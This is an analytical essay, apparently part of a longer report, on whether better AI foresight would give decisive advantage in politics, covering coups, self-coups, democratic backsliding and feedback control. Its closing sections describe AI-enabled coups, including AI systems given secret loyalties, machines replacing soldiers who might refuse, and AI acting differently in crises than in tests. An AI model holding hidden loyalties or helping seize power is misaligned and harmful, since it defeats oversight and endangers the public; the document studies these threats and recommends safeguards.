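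A leader who made one important decision a week would need 29 years to make 1,500. Political decisions might reveal skill faster or more slowly than poker hands do, so the comparison shows only how long a small edge can take to become visible. The 1,500-hand figure also comes from comparing the best and worst 1% of players. With the best and worst 10%, skill took about 6,500 hands to outweigh chance. But the two groups mostly played against other people, and skill should win faster when strong players face weak ones directly.

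There is much weaker evidence that AI forecasters have found something similar in prediction markets. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten reported a startup founder's claim that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on one of them, Kalshi, which would mean doubling the money about every two weeks. An AI can search for mispriced bets and place them on hundreds of markets a week, whereas a person might need hours to find and analyse each opportunity. But this is a single founder's account, and people whose AI systems lost money have less reason to talk about it.

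The founder did not expect to repeat the feat. The AI had already taken most of the easy money, and competitors with similar systems had arrived. Such competition can sharply limit what an edge earns. A constant edge of 0.1 units per bet earns 10 units over 100 bets. But if rivals learn from each bet and reduce the edge by a tenth every time, the total never exceeds 1 unit, however long the betting continues.

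### Testing political advertisements

Election campaigns are one of the few parts of politics where people make many similar decisions and quickly measure the results. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) studies 146 experiments that mostly Democratic campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 through the testing company Swayable. More than 500,000 people watched one of 617 campaign advertisements or an unrelated video, then said how they would vote.

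The average advertisement increased support for the candidate by 2.3 percentage points in 2018 and by 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. Some worked much better than others, with a standard deviation of about half the average effect. Neither academic theories nor campaigners' rules of thumb reliably predicted which advertisements would work best. Hewitt and colleagues made 39 comparisons to see whether a feature, such as an angry tone or an ordinary person as the speaker, had the same effect in different elections. The only consistent result was that pushier advertisements made people like the candidate more in both sets of 2020 races. Those advertisements didn't consistently win more votes.

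Because prediction failed, the campaigns had to test. The researchers simulated what testing would be worth to a Senate campaign, assuming that without it each extra vote costs $200 in advertising.

| Media budget | Extra votes without testing | Extra votes with testing | Cost per vote with testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 5,000 | 6,581 | $152 |
| $5 million | 25,000 | 40,197 | $124 |

A campaign with five times the budget gets almost ten times as much value from testing its ads. It can afford to test more ads on more people, and it then shows the ad that tested best to many more voters. Testing therefore widens the gap between rich and poor campaigns, even when both use it.

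These gains come from a simulation rather than real elections. The simulation assumes that an advertisement that does 50% better than average in a survey will also do 50% better than average on television, where effects are about a hundred times smaller, according to *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*. Nobody has tested this assumption directly, and four of the researchers have a financial interest in Swayable.

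Voters are also hard to persuade, which limits the total effect. Kalla and Broockman examined 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact in general elections almost always failed to persuade meaningful numbers of people. An extra 15,000 votes would have easily changed the result in Florida in 2000, but most statewide races aren't nearly that close.

The edge from testing doesn't last, either. What worked in 2018 often failed in 2020, so campaigns have to test again at each election. Their opponents can buy the same testing service. Swayable's *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* reports that the company ran tests in 2025 for the overwhelming majority of congressional campaigns in battleground districts. If both candidates in a race test equally well, much of the advantage cancels out.

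### How politics differs from poker and trading

Five conditions largely determine whether a small edge adds up to a decisive advantage. The table compares poker and short-term trading on each with the most important political decisions, such as whether to start a war or challenge a party leader.

| Condition | Online poker | Short-term trading | Major political decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | Thousands a month | Often hundreds a week | A few in a career |
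| Independence | High, since every hand starts with a new shuffle | Moderate, but a crash moves most prices together | Low, since each outcome changes the next situation |
| Speed of feedback | Minutes | Minutes to months | Months to decades, and often disputed |
| Survivable losses | Yes, with small stakes | Yes, without much borrowing | Often not |
| Opponents who adapt | Yes, but weak players keep arriving | Yes, and they remove opportunities | Yes, and they may join forces |

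Slow feedback makes it hard even to find out who has an edge. A player with no skill will win at least 55 of 100 even-odds contests about 18% of the time. It takes around 600 contests to have a good chance of telling a 55% player from a lucky one. Poker players can play that many hands in about ten hours, but no president makes 600 comparable decisions about war. A leader therefore has to judge a strategic adviser mainly by its record on other tasks, such as short-range forecasting, and skill at those tasks may not carry over to strategy.

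Political losses are also harder to survive, because leaders usually can't freely choose how much to risk. An investor can limit a risky bet to 10% of a fund, but a general who attempts a coup has to commit fully. If it fails, the general may go to prison and have no further chances to benefit from being right 55% of the time. In an all-or-nothing attempt, a predictive edge helps only by raising the chance that the one attempt succeeds.

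Rivals' adaptation can hurt a winner more in politics than in markets. A trader who keeps winning loses opportunities as others copy the method. A successful country can face the same copying, and may also frighten its neighbours into an alliance against it. If ten equal rivals each hold one unit and two of them unite against the leader, the leader becomes the smaller player, and an edge helps a player less when it starts with fewer units.

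Winning can also make later political contests easier, which rarely happens in poker. A party that wins office can appoint officials, direct spending and set the agenda, so a few early successes may raise its chances from 55% to 65% in the contests that follow. The results are then no longer independent, and either an edge or luck in a small early contest could have large effects.

A large government makes thousands of routine choices about whom to appoint, which cases to investigate, how to word a message and where to send money. Many of these choices are repeated, their results can be checked quickly, and mistakes usually do little harm. An adviser with a small predictive edge could accumulate a substantial advantage from them long before anyone consulted it on a rare, dramatic decision such as whether to go to war.

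## Can a planner succeed without predicting far ahead?

Routine choices like these also need little foresight. Planners do need to forecast what their actions will cause, which is the starting premise of the case against superhuman strategy. But those forecasts may only have to reach as far as the next chance to change course.

### Steering by feedback

A thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees all winter without a weather forecast. It measures the temperature, turns the heating on if the room is too cold, and measures again. Engineers call this feedback control. It depends on only one prediction, that the heating will warm the room before the next check. A LessWrong commenter wrote that an agent has no control beyond its ability to predict. This is true only in the weak sense that control requires some prediction, which can be as short-range as the thermostat's.

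A planner has to check more often when errors grow faster. Suppose a government wants to hold its support at a certain level, and any gap from that level doubles every month if nobody acts. Its polls are off by one point. After each poll, the government closes the gap the poll shows, but a one-point gap remains and grows until the next correction.

| Time between corrections | Largest gap |
|---|---|
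| One week | 1.2 points |
| One month | 2 points |
| Three months | 8 points |
| Six months | 64 points |

With monthly corrections, the gap stays within 2 points whether for one year or ten, although a forecast based on a single poll would be worthless after about seven months. New shocks would add something to each figure. Late information does as much harm as rare corrections. If the government corrects monthly but its polls are two months old, the gap reaches 8 points.

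The government can also lose control if its levers are too weak. If it can shift its support by at most 5 points a month, it can close a gap of 9 points, which shrinks to 4, doubles to 8, shrinks to 3, and so on. But a gap of 12 points shrinks to 7, doubles to 14, and keeps growing whatever the government does.

A control system's speed, accuracy and strength can partly substitute for one another. In experimental fusion reactors, magnets hold a turbulent plasma in place. The control system doesn't need to predict the turbulence far ahead because it adjusts the magnets many times a second, before small movements can grow.

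### Holding a chaotic system in place

In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke of the University of Maryland showed that tiny nudges can keep even a chaotic system on a regular path. A chaotic system contains many such paths. It follows one for a while whenever it happens to come close, then drifts away because the path is unstable. Their method has four steps:

1. Watch the system and find a regular path worth keeping it on.
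2. Estimate how quickly it drifts off that path, and how far a small change in some adjustable setting would move it.
3. Wait until the system wanders close to the path.
4. Each time it comes round again, change the setting just enough to put it back.

May's population equation is chaotic when the birth rate is 3.9. A population at exactly 74.4% of the maximum would stay there forever, but any error nearly doubles each year and changes direction. Close to that level:

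next year's error ≈ −1.9 × this year's error + 0.19 × change in birth rate

To make next year's error zero, the controller should change the birth rate by about ten times this year's error, or 0.1 for each percentage point. The table shows a population that starts at 75%.

| Year | Without control | With control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 74.3% |
| 2 | 76.6% | 74.4% |
| 3 | 69.8% | 74.4% |
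| 5 | 57.1% | 74.4% |
| 7 | 16.6% | 74.4% |

The first nudge raises the birth rate by less than 2%, and the later ones are much smaller. But if the controller can change the birth rate by at most 0.1, the method works only when the population is within about one point of the target. A population that starts outside that range may take decades to drift into it, and a large enough shock would push it out again, so the controller would have to wait again.

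Later in 1990, William Ditto, Steven Rauseo and Mark Spano showed that the method also works on a physical system. They used it to steady a chaotically swaying metal ribbon by slightly adjusting a magnetic field. Such small adjustments work because chaotic systems are sensitive to small changes, which also makes them hard to predict. In the 1980s NASA used the same sensitivity to redirect an old spacecraft to a comet with very little fuel.

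### What politics may not supply

Ott, Grebogi and Yorke's method doesn't require the system's equations, but like the tests for chaos, it requires a record in which the system comes close to the same state many times. Political records rarely show this, and when a country does return to a similar state, its people remember what happened last time.

The measurements also have to arrive before the error has grown, and the lever has to work quickly and in a known direction. Central banks come fairly close to meeting these conditions. They can't forecast inflation five years ahead, but they measure it monthly and raise interest rates when it is too high. But a rate change can take a year or more to have its full effect, so they can easily act too late or overdo it. The effects of most other political levers, such as speeches, sanctions and reforms, are much harder to measure.

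Other people are also trying to influence events. A well-timed intervention might sway a wavering coalition, but if its leaders notice and respond the same afternoon, the effect may disappear. Rivals who notice and respond faster than a cleverer planner can cancel its small interventions without understanding the plan.

Small nudges can also keep a system only on paths it could already follow. A mediator might use a similar method to keep a quarrelsome coalition together from one budget to the next, but a planner would need a great deal of force to turn the country into something it has never been.

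The mathematician John von Neumann is said to have hoped that meteorologists would predict the stable parts of the weather and control the unstable ones. Forecasts have become far better in the seventy years since, but nobody can steer a hurricane. According to AI Impacts, people can influence the weather a little, for example by seeding clouds, but controlling it would require adjusting the inputs daily as new uncertainties grew.

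### Plans that suit many futures

A planner who can't correct course often enough can look for a plan that works tolerably whatever happens. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed a method for this called robust decision making. Analysts use a computer model to test a proposed plan against hundreds or thousands of possible futures, without asking which is most likely. They find the conditions in which the plan fails and revise it. Water managers have used the method to plan for shortages on the Colorado River.

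In a hypothetical case, a country buys its gas from a neighbour that may cut off the supply. The table gives the total cost of three plans in billions of dollars. Regret is how much more a plan costs in a given future than the best plan for that future.

| Plan | Supply continues | Supply is cut off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep buying | 10 | 60 | 35 |
| Switch supplier now | 25 | 25 | 15 |
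| Build a backup terminal | 14 | 32 | 7 |

Whatever happens, some other plan would have been cheaper than the backup terminal, but never by much. It has the lowest average cost when the chance of a cut-off is between 12.5% and about 61%. A government that puts the chance at around a third can therefore choose the terminal without a better forecast and without knowing which year a cut-off would come. Below 12.5%, it would do better to keep buying, so a rough forecast is still useful.

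Robust plans protect only against futures that somebody has thought of. They also work better for managing a river than for facing an enemy, because an enemy who learns of the plan can look for the conditions in which it fails.

### Waiting, hedging and narrowing the outcomes

A planner who keeps options open can need much less foresight. Suppose a government is deciding whether to recognise a rebel movement that has an even chance of winning a civil war. Recognising the rebels today gains 10 points if they win and loses 10 if they don't, for an average of zero. If the government waits until the war is decided, it can avoid backing the loser, but it gains only 7 points if the rebels win because they are less grateful. Waiting gains an average of 3.5 points. To do as well by acting today, the government would need a forecaster who picks the winner 85% of the time.

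President Kennedy kept his options open during the Cuban missile crisis by choosing a naval blockade over an immediate air strike. The blockade gave the Soviet leaders time to back down, and he could still have ordered the strike later. Germany's war plan in 1914 left much less room for correction. On 1 August the Kaiser, hoping that Britain and France would stay out of the war, asked his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise such a move, because the army's deployment had taken a year to plan.

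A planner who can survive failures can also try several routes to the same goal. If five independent routes each have a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 67% (1 − 0.8^5). Planners do much better when any one success is enough than when every step has to work.

A planner who can't predict which side will win can hedge between them. A company may donate to both main parties, and a small state may stay on good terms with two rival powers. The hedger gains less than it would by backing only the winner, and may annoy both sides.

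Finally, a planner can change the situation so that fewer outcomes are possible. A government that enlarges its majority no longer has to worry about losing a confidence vote because one lawmaker is ill. Officials who can't predict next year's hurricanes can still stop people from building on the most exposed coast. These measures usually take money, votes or authority, so they are easiest for planners who are already powerful.

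### The dispute over AI

Heninger (2023) argues in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* that if players can't predict what will happen, they can't plan a strategy that works consistently, so chaos limits how skilled they can become. Critics answered that good pinball players do perform consistently. As Heninger's own essay explains, they do so by catching the ball on the flippers and aiming for ramps that return it, scoring mostly where the motion is regular.

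Heninger and his critics agree that expert players avoid the chaotic part of the board. Heninger thinks having to avoid it is itself a limit, while his critics think good control usually means avoiding chaos. The critics are right that his calculation of how many bounces anyone can predict is weak evidence about the highest possible score. But some goals require controlling the ball in the chaotic part, such as making it hit the three disks in a chosen order 20 times, and a player can't achieve those by launching the ball well.

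Heninger also suspects that designers made some ramps release extra balls to bring the chaos back. Political opponents can also create chaos. A weaker party may provoke a crisis because confusion is its best chance, and the stronger side may not be able to stay out of it.

Critics of the chaos argument also point out that people build companies and win wars even though they can't predict chaotic systems far ahead. This refutes the claim that chaos makes effective planning impossible, but not Barak and Edelman's claim that AI would have only a small advantage over people with good AI tools. Settling that would require measuring how much predictable structure people have missed, which neither side has done.

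Another reply is that a capable planner would choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable facts. Such a planner would avoid the kind of scheme found in some stories about AI that AI Impacts calls ridiculous. In one, a machine says something that slightly changes a listener's tone of voice in the next conversation, which starts a chain of events that ends in human extinction. No planner could foresee every step, but one that checked the results along the way wouldn't need to.

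Persuasion is similar. AI Impacts argues that an AI could not choose its words by simulating a listener's brain, because chaos would make the simulation wrong within about a second. A human salesperson can't do that either, and instead watches the customer's face and changes the pitch if it isn't working.

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2016 paper, accepts that no AI could write a plan covering every possibility, but argues that one could still adapt to new situations faster than its human opponents. Expert game players can't work out a win from the first move either, but they still beat novices. The paper draws on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who consider long-term political forecasting practically hopeless but describe poker and warfare as uncertain activities in which good moves reliably improve the chance of success.

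The paper's conclusion that limits on prediction do little to cap what AI could do is too strong for politics, where thinking often takes far less time than waiting for results. If a ministry spends five days analysing a policy and then waits 90 days for results, an AI that does the analysis instantly shortens the cycle by only about 5%. The advantage would be much larger in a cyberattack, where each side may respond within seconds.

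Slow or missing feedback also makes it hard to learn which moves are good. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence* cites a 1992 comparison of professions by James Shanteau, in which weather forecasters and livestock judges performed well, while intelligence analysts and parole officers performed badly. The good performers tended to repeat the same task and soon find out whether they had been right. An AI could learn more from each case, but it couldn't learn from results that nobody observes.

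### Barak and Edelman's critics

One critic told Barak and Edelman that a planner could build on slow trends, since wealth and technology have grown for centuries, unlike a chaotic system that wanders within fixed limits. Barak replied that a fairly simple rule predicts such trends over the long run about as well as anything else, because complex rules are more sensitive to noise.

A planner can use a slow trend without predicting better than anyone else. Money, allies and technical skill are useful in almost any future, so a planner who spends ten years accumulating them doesn't need a detailed forecast of year ten. A small advantage in accumulating them could compound over that time.

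Other critics argued that an AI with no edge in long-term planning would still win with short plans, such as hacking computers. Barak expects both attackers and defenders to have AI tools, so hacking would remain a contest with no clear winner. That outcome depends on how evenly matched their tools are, and the unpredictability of politics does not determine this.

Barak also answered the objection that business acumen and military genius plainly exist. He accepts that some leaders are talented, but thinks the best ones also suited their circumstances. For example, Steve Jobs made Apple enormously successful after failing at another computer company, NeXT. The critic replied that circumstances matter in every field, and that a big enough gap in talent can still produce lopsided results. Examples of human leaders can't settle this disagreement, and neither can the Swedish test scores.

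### Decisions that nobody can take back

Limits on prediction constrain planning mainly when a decision's consequences come before the planner can correct it. A finance minister who sets a tax too high can lower it in the next budget. David Cameron called a referendum on leaving the European Union in the hope of settling an argument inside his party, but he lost the vote in June 2016 and resigned, so he couldn't try a different approach. Starting a war is similar, because the attacker can't restore the earlier peace.

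For such decisions, a planner needs to know in advance how the whole plan is likely to turn out, because reacting quickly or learning from mistakes may come too late to help. The forecast may have to reach years ahead and account for opponents who are also adapting. A good adviser might still be able to divide the decision into smaller, reversible steps, as Kennedy did with the blockade, but only if the situation allows it and rivals leave enough time.

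## How much would better foresight help someone trying to seize power?

Better forecasting would help more with some ways of seizing power than with others, because each depends on different forecasts. A decision to seize power by force usually can't be taken back, but there are slower ways to gain power. In a coup, soldiers or other insiders try to remove the leader, and the result is usually clear within days. In a self-coup, a leader already in office suddenly takes powers the constitution withholds. Other elected leaders weaken the courts, the press and other checks on their power step by step, over years.

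| Route | What the planner most needs to predict | How far ahead | Chances to correct course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coup | Which side soldiers will expect to win | Hours or days | Almost none |
| Self-coup | Whether security forces will obey and other institutions will give way | Hours to weeks | Few |
| Gradual weakening of checks | How courts, allies and voters will react to each step | Weeks or months at a time, for years | Many |

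### Coups succeed about half the time

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) lists 457 coup attempts in 94 countries, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. It includes only open, illegal attempts by soldiers or other state insiders to remove the country's leader. An attempt counted as a success if the plotters held power for at least seven days.

Coup attempts have become rarer since the mid-1960s. From 2003 to 2010, 12 of 18 succeeded, but if the true odds of success were still even, chance alone would produce at least 12 successes about 12% of the time. According to Timoneda, about half of all attempts also failed in a second dataset, which goes back to 1946.

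A success rate so close to 50% barely helps a forecaster predict whether a given attempt will succeed. Knowing the region adds little, because the rate was between 46% and 56% everywhere except Europe, which had only 12 attempts.

Coups also leave little time to improve a forecast. On 29 August 2026, soldiers fought forces loyal to Niger's military government in the capital for several hours before the defence ministry said it had regained control, according to allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026). Powell and Thyne added the attempt to their list that day and planned to record its outcome within a week. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) advises American officials to prepare for coups in advance because the early hours matter most.

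### What soldiers expect of one another

In *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh tries to explain why half of coups fail, using 471 attempts from 1950 to 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. He argues that a coup is a coordination problem, in which each officer wants to end up on the winning side and so tries to guess what the others will do. He found two older theories inadequate. One treats a coup as a battle, which the stronger force wins, and the other treats it as an election, in which officers back the side they prefer.

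War on the Rocks reports that most of the officers told Singh their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. They backed the side they thought was more likely to win, out of self-interest and a sense of responsibility for their soldiers. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that judging a coup's chances while it is happening is hard, and choosing the wrong side is very dangerous.

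Suppose an officer who joins a coup gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 4 if it fails, while staying loyal brings no gain or loss. If *p* is the chance of success, joining is worthwhile only when:

*p* − 4(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > 80%

If every officer thinks a coup has a 90% chance of success, they all join and it succeeds, but if they all think the chance is 70%, they stay loyal and it fails. The officers may dislike the government equally in both cases. Even a forecaster who knew their hidden preferences would need to know what they believed about each other, and a single rumour could change those beliefs within an hour.

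Shared expectations can also make the outcome easier to predict. *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (Little 2017) models officers who want to join a coup only if others do. If a government has already survived an attempt, they all know it is relatively strong. They may hold back however unhappy they become, because each expects the others to. Coordination makes a coup hardest to predict when officers are unsure what the others expect.

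One weakness of Singh's interviews is that an officer who backed a coup out of conviction may later find it safer to say he followed the likely winner. The case studies also come mainly from Ghana, as Sutton notes, though the statistics cover the world. If Singh is right, the most valuable information doesn't exist until shortly before the outcome, so an adviser could study the officers for a year and still not know what they will believe on the night of the coup.

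### Self-coups and South Korea's martial law

*Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith, 2024) documents 147 verified self-coups from 1950 to 2022, or about two a year. Powell and Thyne exclude self-coups, so the 50% success rate in their data doesn't apply to them. *The Rise of the Autogolpe and Why These Inside Coups Succeed* (Jancuk, 2026) reports that self-coups succeed more often than ordinary coups. This is plausible because the leader already commands the army and the police. In 2021, for example, Tunisia's president froze parliament, dismissed the prime minister and later rewrote the constitution to expand his own powers.

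South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law late on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly and the election commission. About two and a half hours later, 190 lawmakers voted unanimously to revoke martial law, and he lifted it later that morning. The Assembly impeached him on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025.

In February 2026, a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection (Verfassungsblog, *The Price of Constitutional Subversion*, 2026). He has appealed. In a separate case, an appeal court cut his sentence to 23 years on 4 December 2026 for ordering drones into North Korea to create a pretext for martial law (Xinhua, *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years*, 2026).

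The table separates what people could have known beforehand from what was still open that night.

| Fact | Who could have known it |
|---|---|
| Yoon was unpopular and faced a hostile majority | Anyone, for months |
| The Assembly could revoke martial law by majority vote | Anyone, since it was in the constitution |
| Yoon's circle was planning martial law | Insiders, perhaps from March 2024 |
| How many lawmakers and citizens would reach the Assembly | Nobody with confidence before that night |
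| Whether particular officers would carry out their orders | Nobody with confidence before they received them |

According to GIGA (2025), a German research institute, opposition lawmakers speculated from July 2024 that Yoon's choices for defence minister and key commands were a prelude to martial law. Yoon had given senior security posts to people who had attended his high school. Anyone who judged by those appointments alone might have expected the army to obey him.

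During South Korea's 2024 martial law crisis, some officers refused or delayed their orders. The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025) gives lower-ranking soldiers much of the credit for the self-coup's failure. GIGA says it failed only because opposition parties and the public resisted so quickly, and notes that many of the deployed units complied. The Constitutional Court attributed the quick vote to lift martial law to both public resistance and "the passive execution of duties by the military and police" (translated in Korea Pro's *Full text*, 2025).

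These accounts give different weight to the soldiers and the crowd, but neither group's behaviour was determined in advance. The 190 votes were 39 more than a majority of the 300 seats, but that margin was not assured, because some lawmakers had to climb walls to get in and others never got in. According to GIGA, a less amateurish attempt might have succeeded.

Even so, Yoon didn't need a superhuman adviser to see that he was taking a terrible risk. The Assembly's power to stop him was public knowledge, and so was his unpopularity. *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration* cites a poll taken soon afterwards in which 85% of people disapproved of what he had done. In *Rethinking South Korea's Failed Martial Law Declaration* (2025), the political scientist Stephan Haggard includes "above all miscalculation" among the personal factors in such episodes. Better advice could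 have corrected much of Yoon's error without a prediction of what any particular officer would do.

### Weakening checks over years

Coups have become rare in richer countries, and Haggard writes that elected leaders are now the usual threat to democracy there. These leaders often begin by restricting civil liberties and intimidating the press. They also try to weaken the courts and control other branches of government. The most serious stage is undermining elections, either by interfering with them or by persuading people that fair elections were rigged.

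*Democracy Report 2026*, from the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, found that nearly a quarter of the world's countries were becoming less democratic in 2025. Ten of them were new to the list, including Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to Re: Russia, V-Dem's director, Staffan Lindberg, says the current decline is much slower than those of the twentieth century and usually less complete. The United States is an exception to this slow pace. Its score on V-Dem's index of liberal democracy fell by 24% in a single year, although the report found its elections largely unaffected so far.

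This route seems to suit a good short-range forecaster best. A leader can ask whether a court will block a particular law or whether a coalition partner will leave over it, then see the answer within months and adjust. A small edge can add up because there are many steps, failure is often survivable, and feedback is fairly quick.

Being able to retry failed steps may matter more than better foresight. A five-step plan with even odds at each step has about a 3% chance of success, but allowing up to three tries at each step raises that to 51%.

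| Chance of success per try | One try at each step | Up to three tries at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 51% |
| 55% | 5% | 62% |

If better advice adds five percentage points to the chance that each try succeeds, the hurried leader's overall chance of success rises by 2 points and the patient leader's by 11. But patience adds 48 points even without better advice. These figures assume that the tries are independent and that failure does the leader no harm. In practice, a failed attempt to control the courts may alarm voters and unite the opposition, which makes the next attempt harder.

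The slow route also depends on things that forecasters predict badly. A leader who takes eight years will probably face at least one national election, and perhaps a recession or a war that nobody foresaw. Haggard's list of countries where democracy has declined includes Brazil, where voters removed President Jair Bolsonaro in 2022. Slow change also gives opponents time to organise and consult their own advisers.

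Nobody can calculate a success rate for this route that is comparable to the one for coups. V-Dem records whether a country's democracy is declining, but several leaders may have contributed to a decline, or no particular leader may have caused it. Its figures also leave out leaders who wanted to weaken democracy but failed to do so.

### What a few percentage points would be worth

Alexander roughly guesses that the best possible AI would give events that happen 4 to 12 percentage points more probability than a strong prediction market would. Suppose, for illustration, that better forecasts raised the success rate of coups by the same amount, from 49.7% to between 53.7% and 61.7%. Over the 457 attempts from 1950 to 2010, that would have meant roughly 18 to 55 more successful coups.

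This calculation is not an estimate, because more accurate forecasts don't raise the chance of success in this way. They help plotters tell good opportunities from bad ones, but don't make any particular attempt more likely to work. Plotters gain only if the forecasts change what they do.

Suppose plotters are planning 100 coups that each seem to have a 50% chance of success. If they launch them all, about 50 succeed. An AI then sorts the plans into 50 with a 64% chance and 50 with a 36% chance, which corresponds to the 4-point gain. If the plotters launch only the better half, their success rate rises from 50% to 64%, but the number of successful coups falls from about 50 to about 32 because they attempt half as many.

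Better odds would also lead to coup attempts that nobody would otherwise have made. Zhu's thesis *Leadership Transitions and Survival* finds that the expected chance of success significantly affects whether people attempt a coup. If the AI also found 28 abandoned plans with a 64% chance of success, and the plotters revived them, the number of successful coups would return to about 50. Nobody knows how many such plans exist. Powell and Thyne exclude plots and rumours because they are hard to verify, and because governments sometimes invent plots to justify repression.

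The historical success rate is a poor starting point for the same reason. It covers only attempts that somebody thought worth launching, so it can't show how the abandoned plots would have turned out.

A forecast of failure would also not deter some leaders. Yoon's defence minister testified that the president had linked the timing of martial law to opposition moves against his wife, who faced several corruption allegations. A leader who expects to lose everything by doing nothing may accept very poor odds, and others may not believe the forecast.

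Finally, the government might have the same AI as the plotters and could use it to find and correct the weaknesses they plan to exploit. Officers who learned of a forecast might also change sides because of it.

### Replacing the people who might refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could make seizing power depend much less on other people. Even a dictator needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to run the state, and their ability to refuse has always limited what a small group can do. If AI systems and robots could do this work, a leader might no longer need the support of soldiers and officials.

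AI could help someone seize power in at least three ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to one person. Someone who builds AI could give it a secret loyalty that persists after the government or the army adopts it. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them for strategy, persuasion, cyberattacks and weapons design to gain power.

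Only the last of these depends much on better advice. The other two would remove a main source of uncertainty rather than predict it. In South Korea, Yoon could not be sure which officers would obey, and a better forecast could only have given him the odds. A leader whose orders went to obedient machines would not have this uncertainty.

If a plan needs 20 people to obey, and each independently has a 95% chance of doing so, the chance that they all obey is 36% (0.95^20). Replacing 15 of them with perfectly reliable machines would raise it to 77% (0.95^5) without improving anyone's forecasts. Real soldiers' decisions are not independent because, as Singh emphasises, soldiers watch each other. Replacing most of them would therefore also make coordination easier, since fewer people would need to guess what the others were about to do.

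The argument depends on machines being able to do most of the work of an army and a government, which they can't yet. Until they can, a leader still has to persuade or command the people whose work machines can't do. The leader would also have to trust the machines, and an AI system that behaves well in tests may act differently in a crisis its designers didn't anticipate. Even if the machines obeyed, the leader couldn't be sure how foreign governments, the public or rivals with their own AI would respond.

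Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers build AI systems that refuse to help with coups, check them for secret loyalties and give several independent institutions access to the most capable ones. If those safeguards worked, anyone planning to seize power would again depend on subordinates who might refuse.
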